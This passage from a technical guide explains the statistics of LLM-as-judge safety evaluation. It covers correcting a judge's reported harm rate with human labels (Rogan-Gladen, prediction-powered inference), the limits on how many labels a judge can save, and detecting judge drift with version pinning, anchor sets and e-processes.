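The rule should also limit the number of attempts. If a judge fails, its prompt can be revised using the tuning items, but the next test needs fresh responses. Even with fresh responses, repeated tests make a lucky pass more likely. If every version has a true shortfall exactly equal to the margin, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of five passes is about 23%.

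## Correcting the reported rate with a small stream of human labels

An evaluator can still get a sound metric from an imperfect judge by measuring the judge's errors and correcting the reported rate for them. In the running example, the judge reports a harm rate of 9.25% when the true rate is 5%, and an evaluator can find most of that difference with a few hundred human labels. One method uses the labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then uses those to estimate the true rate from the reported one. Another subtracts the judge's verdict from the human label on each labeled item, averages the results, and adds that average to the judge's reported rate.

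### Working backwards from the judge's error rates

Epidemiologists faced this problem decades ago with medical tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and explained how to adjust it. The adjustment starts from the earlier formula for the reported rate, in which prevalence is the true rate. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

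reported rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

The last term is the rate that the judge would report if every response were harmless. Moving it to the left and dividing gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the running example, this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 5%.

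The denominator is Youden's J, which also measures how much a judge shrinks the difference between two models. Dividing by J reverses the shrinkage but enlarges any error in the inputs. The table shows this for judges of decreasing quality when 5% of responses are harmful.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Reported rate | Change in the corrected rate if the reported rate is 1 point off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
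| 90% | 95% | 0.85 | 9.25% | 1.2 points |
| 70% | 70% | 0.40 | 32% | 2.5 points |
| 55% | 55% | 0.10 | 45.5% | 10 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | Undefined |

In the last row, the judge flags half of all responses regardless of how many are harmful, so its reported rate contains no information about the true rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the formula fails whenever a test is equally likely to be positive for true cases and for everyone else.

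The correction can also produce a negative harm rate. If 1% of responses are harmful, the judge in the running example reports 5.85%. An evaluator who measures its specificity as 94% instead of 95% will calculate a harm rate of −0.2%, because a judge with 94% specificity would be expected to flag 6% of responses even if none were harmful. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that negative estimates are common. Software usually replaces them with zero, but a reader should not take that zero as evidence that the model is harmless.

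### A confidence interval for the corrected rate

The corrected rate is uncertain for three reasons: the judge has graded a limited number of responses, and people have labelled a limited number of harmful and of harmless ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine these in one standard error:

SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J

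Here p is the reported rate on n judged responses and θ is the corrected rate. The judge's specificity is q₀, estimated from m₀ harmless responses, and its sensitivity is q₁, estimated from m₁ harmful ones.

Suppose people label 500 of the 10,000 responses, chosen at random, and the judge alone grades the other 9,500. The labelled sample will contain about 25 harmful responses and 475 harmless ones, and the standard error is 1.22 percentage points. Because almost all the responses are harmless, more than four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, even though far more labels went into estimating specificity than sensitivity.

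A simple 95% interval would be the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's version of this is known to perform poorly. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each labelled group before calculating the rates, makes a similar small adjustment to the reported rate, and shifts the interval's centre slightly. For the running example, the adjusted interval runs from about 2.5% to 7.6%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would be much narrower, from about 8.7% to 9.8%, and would not include the true rate.

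A medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows how having too few labels can undermine the correction. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data were compatible with a rate of zero. The test was good, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 97%, but the study that measured its specificity included only 32 people without HIV. That small sample accounts for about four-fifths of the variance in the corrected estimate.

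In simulations by Lee and colleagues, their intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate almost never did. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often six chatbots won users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a site that compares pairs of responses. The intervals were again reliable, but 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### How to divide the labels between harmful and harmless responses

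Lee and colleagues also propose a way to narrow the interval without adding labels:

1. Label a small pilot sample, such as ten harmful and ten harmless responses, and make rough estimates of sensitivity and specificity.
2. Divide the judge's error rate on harmless responses by its error rate on harmful ones. Call the result κ.
3. Out of m labels in total, use m / (1 + (1/p − 1) × √κ) for harmful responses and the rest for harmless ones.

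In the running example, κ is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5, so 500 labels divide into 63 harmful and 437 harmless responses. This gives a standard error of about 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 for an equal split.

A plain random sample does just as well here, also giving about 1.2 points. The formula uses the reported rate in place of the true one, which is reasonable when the judge is accurate but not when the reported rate is nearly double the true rate. Using the corrected 5% instead would give about 35 harmful responses, closer to the 25 in a random sample.

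The allocation is also hard to apply, because nobody knows which responses are harmful before labelling them. Finding 63 harmful responses by random sampling would take about 1,260 labels. The allocation is therefore most useful to an evaluator who already has labelled responses and wants to know which to run through a new judge.

### Adding the average gap between people and the judge

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It relies on a simple identity, which holds for any set of responses:

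human rate = judge's rate + average of (human label − judge's verdict)

Each human label or judge verdict is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The judge's rate is easy to measure on thousands of responses. Estimating the average gap between human labels and judge verdicts requires human labels, but only on a random sample. Suppose people find 25 harmful responses among the 500 they label, and the judge flags 46 of the same 500. The gap is (25 − 46) / 500 = −4.2 percentage points. The judge flags 9.25% of the other 9,500, so the corrected estimate of the harmful rate is 9.25% − 4.2% = 5.05%.

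The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because a random sample gets the average gap right on average. But it can be less precise than the human labels alone. Its standard error is

SE = √[ variance of the judge's verdicts / n + variance of the gap / m ]

where m is the number of human labels. The gap is −1 for the 4.75% of responses that the judge wrongly flags, +1 for the 0.5% that it misses, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.0525 − 0.0425² = 0.0507. The variance of the human labels themselves is only 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. PPI therefore has a standard error of 1.05 points, while simply averaging the 500 human labels gives 0.97. Harm is so rare in this set that the judge makes more mistakes (525) than there are harmful responses (500), so predicting its mistakes is harder than predicting harm.

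Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate on labelled responses + λ × (judge's rate on the others − judge's rate on labelled responses)

The judge is now used to detect whether the labelled sample was unusual. If it flags 10.4% of the labelled responses but only 9.2% of the others, the sample probably contained more harm than the rest of the set, and the estimate should be lowered. Giving this adjustment a weight of 0 leaves the judge out, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI.

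The weight that minimises the variance is

λ = covariance of human labels and judge's verdicts / [ (1 + m/n) × variance of the judge's verdicts ]

For yes-or-no verdicts, the main part of this formula is the difference between the harm rate among responses the judge flags and the rate among those it clears. These rates are 48.6% and 0.6%, so a flag raises the chance of harm by about 48 points and should count as 0.48 of a harmful response instead of a whole one. The factor (1 + m/n) lowers this weight slightly, to 0.46, because the judge's rate on the other responses also has some sampling error.

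Tuning reduces the standard error to 0.76 points, for an interval of about 3.5% to 6.5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction fits the same formula, with a weight of 1/J, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows. The methods can therefore be compared directly on the same 500 labels:

| Method | Weight on the judge | Standard error | Random human labels needed for the same precision |
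|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.97 points | 500 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.46 | 0.76 points | About 820 |
| Ordinary PPI | 1 | 1.05 points | About 430 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.18 | 1.22 points | About 320 |

Tuned PPI makes the 500 labels as informative as about 820. At the $1.84 per response that Souly and colleagues paid, the extra 320 labels would have cost about $590. The other two corrections give the judge so much weight that the evaluator would do better to use the human labels alone.

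Rogan-Gladen can outperform human labels alone, but only with a very accurate judge. Lee and colleagues calculate the accuracy needed when a judge has equal sensitivity and specificity and has graded an unlimited number of responses. Both rates must be at least 85% when half the responses are harmful, about 96% when 5% are, and 99% when 1% are. In their poster at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they report that none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though stronger judges came closer.

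### A direct comparison of the corrections

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that part of the order in the table holds in general. With large random samples and a judge that does better than chance, ordinary PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, tuned PPI is as precise as any standard method that makes no further assumptions.

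The researchers tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. In each of 1,000 trials, they treated a random tenth of the votes, about 41 to 49, as the human labels and calculated a 90% interval for Claude's win rate.

| Method | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|
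| Tuned PPI and two equivalent methods | 27–30 points |
| Ordinary PPI | 35–44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 points |

The Rogan-Gladen interval contained the true win rate every time, but it is almost useless because it covers most of the range from 0 to 100%. Intervals around the judges' raw rates were narrow but unreliable, and for three of the six pairings of judge and opponent they never contained the true win rate.

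The comparison doesn't include an estimate from human labels alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes would give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide, so using these judges probably didn't reduce the number of human labels needed. The experiment is good evidence for choosing tuned PPI over the other corrections, but it gives no reason to use a weak judge.

Many safety judges give a score instead of a yes or no. Chen and colleagues extend the method by replacing each score with the average human label for responses that received it. If people label 30% of the responses with a score of 3 as harmful, each 3 counts as 0.3. In simulations, this was more precise than using a single weight when human ratings did not rise evenly with the judge's scores.

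### Where the human labels come from

All these comparisons assume that people label a random sample of the responses being graded. The ICML 2026 summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes methods like PPI as often, though not always, more reliable than Rogan-Gladen. Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the labels come from other responses.

Suppose the evaluator reuses the 500 labels to grade a new model, and only 1% of the new model's responses are harmful. The judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, so it flags 5.85% of the responses as harmful. Rogan-Gladen recovers the true rate, (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 1%. Ordinary PPI subtracts the old gap of 4.25 points and gives 1.6%. Tuned PPI is the least accurate, at about 3.4%, because it starts from the old model's 5% and adjusts only partway for the drop in the judge's rate.

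Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. It needs the judge's error rates to stay the same across datasets, but the harm rate can change. PPI needs no assumption about error rates, but its labelled responses must come from the set being graded. If the evaluator used the judge's verdicts to choose which responses people label, both methods also need the sampling weights.

This correction assumes that the judge's error rates are constant, which is a strong assumption. In the earlier example of family bias, the judge reported harm rates of 9.25% for model A and 6.4% for model B, although the true rate was 5% for both. Applying A's error rates to both models corrects A to 5% but B to 1.6%. The false difference between the models grows from 2.9 to 3.4 percentage points, and B's corrected rate is further from the truth than its uncorrected one. *Comparison requires valid measurement*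 (2026) warns of similar false differences between attack success rates.

A change in the mix of responses can have a similar effect. When the new model in an earlier example refused less often, the judge's specificity fell to 87% and the reported rate was 16.85%. Correcting with the old specificity of 95% gives 13.9%, still far above the true 5%. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for each kind of response, such as short and long ones, and correcting each group before averaging. This works only if the evaluator knows which differences matter.

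Fiedler tested the danger with real models, using exam questions with known answers from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimated difference, with 95% intervals for the corrected figures.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
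| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Using shared error rates for both models made Gemma look far worse than Qwen, although Gemma was better. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Tuned PPI correctly ranked Gemma higher but overstated the difference.

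Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the difference is close to zero. On biology, this check clearly showed a problem, but it can miss smaller ones. On mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Using shared error rates still put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

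The safest routine is therefore to draw a new random sample for every model or dataset, have people label it, and use tuned PPI. Evaluators should report the corrected rate and its interval, the method, and the number and source of the labels. Fiedler also asks for the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals, and for weaker claims when J is low. Evaluators who cannot collect new labels can use Rogan-Gladen with older ones, but they should state that the result depends on the judge's error rates staying constant.

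### Why the judge may save at most half the labels

Tuned PPI was worth 1.6 times as many human labels in the running example, and grading millions more responses with the judge would hardly improve on that. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

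1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The proof treats the judge as a black box and assumes that people label a random sample. In the running example ρ² is 0.41, so the limit is 1.7.

They then prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. The multiplier is then at most two, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels. For an exam, the condition holds when the judge's rate of agreement with the answer key is no higher than the model's score. For a safety test, it holds when the judge's rate of agreement with people is no higher than the share of the model's responses that are safe. The running example meets the condition, because the judge is right on 94.75% of responses and 95% are safe.

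A judge near the limit would catch all 500 harmful responses but wrongly flag another 500. With its verdicts, each human label would be as informative as about 1.9 human labels without them.

For safety metrics, the condition depends on how rare harm is. In the next table, the judge's sensitivity stays at 90% and its specificity at 95%.

| Share of responses that are harmful | Share that the judge gets wrong | Largest possible multiplier |
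|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 6.0% | 3.1 |
| 5% | 5.25% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 5.05% | 1.15 |

The same judge reduces the number of human labels needed by more than two-thirds when the model being evaluated misbehaves half the time, but by only about an eighth when it misbehaves 1% of the time. A developer whose new model gives harmful responses to 0.5% of requests would need a judge that is right more than 99.5% of the time for the limit not to apply.

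New models are therefore the hardest to evaluate with few human labels. A new model may be better than every available judge on tests of ability. On safety tests, harm becomes rarer as models improve, so the judge needs to be more accurate.

In experiments, the savings were often smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B grade other models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The multiplier stayed below two except when a strong judge graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the multiplier also stayed below two for every model in MT-Bench.

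High agreement with human raters does not guarantee that a grader will reduce the number of human labels needed. A program that flagged 5% of the 10,000 responses at random would agree with people 90.5% of the time and report the right harm rate. But its verdicts would be unrelated to the human labels, so the evaluator would need just as many labels as before to confirm that rate.

The limit leaves several ways to save more human labels. Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce, and a specialised judge trained on plenty of human labels may be very accurate. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the upper limit rises from two to four. A judge can also report a probability instead of a yes or no. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities this way, the multiplier rose but stayed below two for models about as good as the judge or better.

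Choosing which responses people label can reduce the number of labels needed even further, since the limit applies only to random samples. In the running example, labelling about 200 flagged and 300 cleared responses and weighting the results would in theory give a standard error of 0.53 points, the same as labelling about 1,700 responses chosen at random. Like the earlier weighted sample, this estimate is fragile, because a single labelling mistake among the cleared responses could shift it by 0.3 points.

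## Detecting drift after the switch

Suppose that some months after the switch, the reported harm rate in the running example rises from 9.25% to 11.15%. The model under evaluation may have become less safe, with a true harm rate of 7.2% instead of 5%. Or the model may be unchanged, and the judge's specificity may have fallen from 95% to 93%. A loss of sensitivity is even harder to notice, because it slightly lowers the reported rate and so looks like a small improvement in safety.

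Drift is a loss of agreement between the judge and the human standard. It can happen because the judge changed, the responses it grades changed, or people changed their minds about what counts as harmful.

### Three causes of drift

A judge consists of a model, a prompt, the provider's settings and the software that reads the verdict, and a change to any of these can change the labels. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) kept the same Gemini model as judge but told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when unsure. On one set of summaries, only 26% of its overall scores stayed the same. Software can also alter results. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found large shifts in verdicts in an experiment on debates between judges, but could not attribute them to the debates because their program recorded "A" whenever it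 could not read a first-round verdict and kept no log of how often this happened.

An unchanged judge can become less accurate when the responses it grades change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on pairs of answers from weaker, mostly older models, then tested them on answers from stronger ones. On difficult mathematics problems, every judge picked the correct answer less often. Retraining on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points. These judges were specially trained, so a general model with a written rubric may lose less accuracy.

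People's standards can change too, sometimes within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade the output of a model that extracted names from tweets. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after reading more answers they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and saw it in at least five of the nine. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, which would hide the change from anyone studying the labels. Trained safety raters with a settled policy probably shift more slowly, but new kinds of responses can still lead them to reinterpret the policy.

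### Version pinning

Evaluators can prevent some changes to the judge by pinning its version, which means requesting a specific, dated release of the model instead of a general name. For example, the name "chat-latest" refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. An evaluator who requested the judge by that name would have had a different judge after each date.

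A model can also change while keeping its name. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Evaluators also cannot always choose a model's settings. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not accept a custom temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's output varies between runs.

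Providers eventually retire pinned model versions. OpenAI will shut down its dated versions of GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, and those of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Souly and colleagues ran their inexpensive jailbreak judge on GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, but the company announced the January shutdowns only three months ahead. An evaluator who needs the same judge for years can instead use an open-weight model and keep a copy of it, along with the prompt, the settings and the software.

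### What an anchor set can detect

An anchor set is a fixed collection of responses with fixed human labels, which the judge regrades at intervals. Since neither the responses nor the labels change, a lasting change in the judge's agreement with the labels can come only from the judge, including its prompt, settings and software. New models under evaluation, user groups or attacks cannot affect the result.

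Single verdicts may still vary by chance. The evaluator can measure this variation by having the judge grade the anchors several times before it is deployed. If the judge always gives the same output for the same input, even one changed verdict proves that something has changed, although the change may be too small to matter.

The anchor set needs harmless items as well as harmful ones so the evaluator can also detect a loss of specificity. The evaluator should keep anchors, like other test items, out of the judge's prompt and tuning data.

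Anchors cannot reveal that an unchanged judge is failing on new kinds of responses. In an earlier example, the judge's specificity fell from 95% to 87% when the new model refused less often, but its verdicts on the old anchors would have stayed the same. Adding examples of the new responses to the anchor set helps, but someone has to notice the problem first.

### How large a fall 200 anchors can reveal

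Suppose the anchor set includes 200 harmful responses, of which the judge caught 180 (90%) at the start. If it later catches 160 (80%), a test that treats the two results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.005, so a drop this large would be unlikely by chance. If it catches 174 (87%), the p-value is about 0.35, and the difference could easily be chance.

The judge graded the same 200 responses both times, so the two samples are paired. McNemar's test therefore counts only the responses whose verdict changed. If the judge has not changed, each of these is as likely to have gone from caught to missed as the reverse.

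| Newly missed | Newly caught | Caught in total | p-value, separate samples | p-value, same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 160 (80%) | 0.005 | < 0.001 |
| 6 | 0 | 174 (87%) | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | 174 (87%) | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 10 | 174 (87%) | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Comparing verdicts on the same items helps most when the judge is consistent, because few verdicts then change by chance. Suppose the judge has drifted so that it newly misses 4% of harmful responses and newly catches 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this three-point fall, an evaluator needs about 430 harmful anchors with the paired test, or about 1,770 if the analysis ignores the pairing.

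The same calculation applies to harmless anchors. If specificity falls from 95% to 93%, the judge might newly flag 5 of 200 harmless anchors and clear 1 that it used to flag, which is weak evidence of drift (p ≈ 0.22). With 1,000 harmless anchors, the counts would be 25 and 5, which is very strong evidence. Harmless responses are easy to find when harm is rare, so the larger set need not cost much beyond the labeling.

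### Replacing a judge with a newer version

When a pinned version expires, the evaluator knows the date of the change but not its effect. Yang and colleagues had two series of judge models grade the same answers, then used McNemar's test to compare each model with the next in its series. After correction for multiple tests, only 2 of the 18 comparisons were significant, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next larger one. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a reliable improvement.

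Newer judges are not consistently stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced three judges of machine-learning research proposals with newer versions. They used 48 proposals as anchors and compared the results with a larger pool. They measured the shifts in standard deviations of the judges' scores.

| Change of judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on the larger pool | Share of the top-rated 30% replaced |
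|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of the replacement in the last column comes from ordinary variation between runs. Changing the version added about 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

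The anchors overstated Gemma's shift, which was small enough on the pool to be chance. They understated the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which was 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but 0.73 on the pool. An anchor set can therefore show that a judge has changed without showing how much the published metric will move, particularly if the anchors are a different mix of items from those the judge normally grades.

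Zhang and Yang recommend asking three questions in order, with a different response to each problem:

1. Does the new judge still distinguish good items from bad ones? Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each. The evaluator should not use such a judge.
2. Has the order of the items changed by more than ordinary variation? If so, the evaluator should grade the old items again with the new judge or keep the old judge, because no adjustment to the old scores can recover the new order.
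3. Have the scores only moved up or down? In that case, an adjustment based on the anchors may be enough.

The average can hide a change in ranking. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals (0.80) but more lenient on strong ones (0.43), so the effects partly cancelled out. In safety grading, a new judge might flag cautious discussions more often and harmful stories less often, yet report about the same harm rate. Comparing the old and new judges' verdicts for each type of response would reveal this.

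### Checking continuously without more false alarms

An evaluator who tests for drift every week will eventually get a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of one and the results are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

An e-process avoids this by treating the evidence as winnings from a series of bets. The evaluator starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and, before each anchor check, bets that the judge has changed. The payouts make each bet fair if the judge has not changed. By Ville's inequality, the money then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however often the evaluator looks and whenever monitoring stops. In general, an alarm at 1/α units has a false-alarm rate of at most α.

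For the 200 harmful anchors, an evaluator who wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% could draw anchors at random and use this rule:

- If the judge misses the anchor, multiply the money by 20% / 10% = 2.
- If it catches the anchor, multiply the money by 80% / 90% = 0.89.

With an unchanged judge, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1, so the money does not grow on average. If sensitivity has fallen to 80%, the money typically grows by about 4.5% per check and reaches 20 after roughly 70 checks. Detecting a fall to 87% would require smaller bets and about 650 checks. The e-process prevents repeated testing from producing extra false alarms, but small changes still take many checks to detect.

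### Telling a worse product from a changed judge

Li combines an e-process on anchors with a separate monitor of the product that the judge grades:

1. A cheap judge scores every item, and a stronger judge scores a random sample of them. The main monitor uses the strong judge's scores to correct the cheap ones, as in prediction-powered inference. It has an e-process for each combination of topic and quality, such as helpfulness, and looks for falls in the corrected scores.
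2. Before monitoring starts, people label a separate anchor set. After every fifth item, the current strong judge scores one randomly chosen anchor.
3. The anchor monitor follows the gap between the judge's scores and the frozen human labels, with separate bets that the gap has risen and that it has fallen.
4. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the program waits for a set number of further items, called the guard window. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the window ends, the verdict is that the judge changed. Otherwise the verdict is that the product got worse.

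The guard window is necessary because a stricter judge lowers the product's scores and can set off the main monitor before the anchors provide enough evidence that the judge has changed. When both monitors raise an alarm within the window, the program attributes the drop to the judge, even if the product also got worse, because the evaluator can no longer trust the scores.

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items, with a change after item 300. One dataset contained chatbot answers and the other contained summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strong judge, and there were 200 anchors. In some runs Li replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient, and in others Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave it the stricter prompt. The results below are from runs where the judge changed and the product stayed the same. For the stricter prompt, the guard window was 300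 items.

| | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms when nothing changed | 2 of 60 runs | 2 of 60 runs |
| New model identified as a judge change | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Median delay | 498 items | 555 items |
| Stricter prompt identified as a judge change | 57 of 60 runs | 60 of 60 runs |
| Median delay | 370 items | 205 items |

The judge scored one anchor for every five items, so a delay of 498 items is about 100 anchor checks. By comparison, a standard significance test repeated after every check raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on chatbot answers and 67% on summaries. A traditional change detector, calibrated to avoid false alarms, detected the new model in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively.

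With a smaller budget of 50 anchors and one check for every 20 items, the monitor detected the new model in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li simulated a much stricter judge with the same budget and a short guard window, the program wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers. The full method cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything, and the anchors accounted for 20 percentage points of that.

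These experiments measured general quality, and the main monitor detected only falling scores. A more lenient judge raises scores, so it could never cause the monitor to attribute a change to the product by mistake. The results for the new model are therefore a weak test of attribution. In safety grading, a more lenient judge is the greater danger because it makes the harm rate look lower, and only the anchors would trigger an alarm.

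Human raters also need to confirm any finding that the product got worse. The main monitor treats the strong judge as correct, so it would also report a decline if the judge had not changed but was failing on new kinds of responses.

Many safety evaluations grade responses in large batches instead of a continuous stream. For these, it is simpler to grade the whole anchor set before each batch and hold the batch if the result is bad. Grading 200 anchors with Souly and colleagues' judge would cost a few cents at 2024 prices. The e-process is most useful when the judge monitors a deployed model all day and could change at any time.

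### A weekly sample of human labels

People have to label new responses to find failures on them. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe how Netflix did this for a judge that checks short texts explaining why the service recommends a title. Each week people labelled about 300 explanations, including ones the judge had accepted immediately, ones it had accepted after revision and ones it had rejected. The sample favoured newer titles, where problems were most likely to appear. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority label was treated as correct.

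Netflix compared the judge and each individual rater with the majority label. It measured how many bad explanations they rejected, how many good ones they passed, and how often they gave the right reason for a rejection. On each measure, the judge had to meet this condition:

judge's score ≥ average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

The acceptance band widens when raters disagree more. If three raters catch 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad items, the average is 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the judge must catch at least 80%. If they catch 98%, 85% and 72%, the judge needs to catch only 59%. The wider band avoids penalising the judge for a difficult week, but in safety grading it could let a judge pass while missing two-fifths of the harmful responses. A safety team should add a fixed minimum and pool several weeks of data before relying on the standard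 deviation, since three raters give only a rough estimate of it.

Netflix applied the condition separately to newly added titles, and safety evaluators can do the same for new models, attacks and types of harm. They can also read the disagreements, as Netflix did. Kong and colleagues found some explanations that met every criterion but were confusing, and others whose problems were concentrated in one genre, such as stand-up comedy. Neither pattern necessarily affected the agreement scores, but both called for changes to the guidelines. The judge never fell below the band during the five-week trial, so the trial did not test whether the alarm or the automatic retuning works on live drift.

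A sample of 300 reveals false flags better than misses. Suppose people label 150 flagged and 150 cleared responses each week. With the judge in the running example, they will find that about 73 of the flagged responses are harmful. Once the new model that refuses less often is in use, they will find only about 40, and the difference will be obvious within a week.

This fall in precision might also mean that the new model is safer, so the evaluator should multiply precision by the reported rate to get the rate of correct flags. That rate was 48.6% × 9.25% = 4.5% before the change and 26.7% × 16.85% = 4.5% afterwards, so the increase in the reported rate comes entirely from false flags.

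An increase in misses takes much longer to detect. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the expected number of harmful responses among the 150 cleared ones that people label each week rises only from 0.8 to 1.6. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, people would have to label more than 4,000 cleared responses before it and as many after it, and each set would take over six months. Evaluators can shorten this by sampling more heavily from cleared responses that involve new models or attacks, then weighting the results to account for the uneven sampling. They can also use the weighted labels to correct the reported rate.

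At the price Souly and colleagues paid, three ratings of 300 responses would cost about $330 a week. Specialist raters would cost more.

### When to recalibrate, and at what cost

An evaluator who finds drift in an unchanged judge can revise the judge's prompt. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko et al., 2026) tested when to do this, using shopping-chatbot conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and inappropriate personalisation. Each test stream contained 500 chatbot turns, and the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. The judge models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4, stayed the same throughout.

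In the main tests, a program revised the prompt at fixed turns: 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. The table shows one method, which rewrote the GPT judge's scoring rubric, on streams where low scores came first.

| Part of the stream | Average error, in points | Compared with never revising the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | 0.37 | 58% lower |
| Just after the change | 0.66 | 12% higher |
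| After the last revision | 0.52 | 25% lower |

The revised prompt suited the earlier conversations so closely that it did worse than the original prompt when the mix of conversations changed. This may be overfitting, although the experiment does not prove it. All 12 combinations of judge and revision method lost some of their advantage over the original prompt after the change. All regained an advantage by the end, but most did not return to their earlier level.

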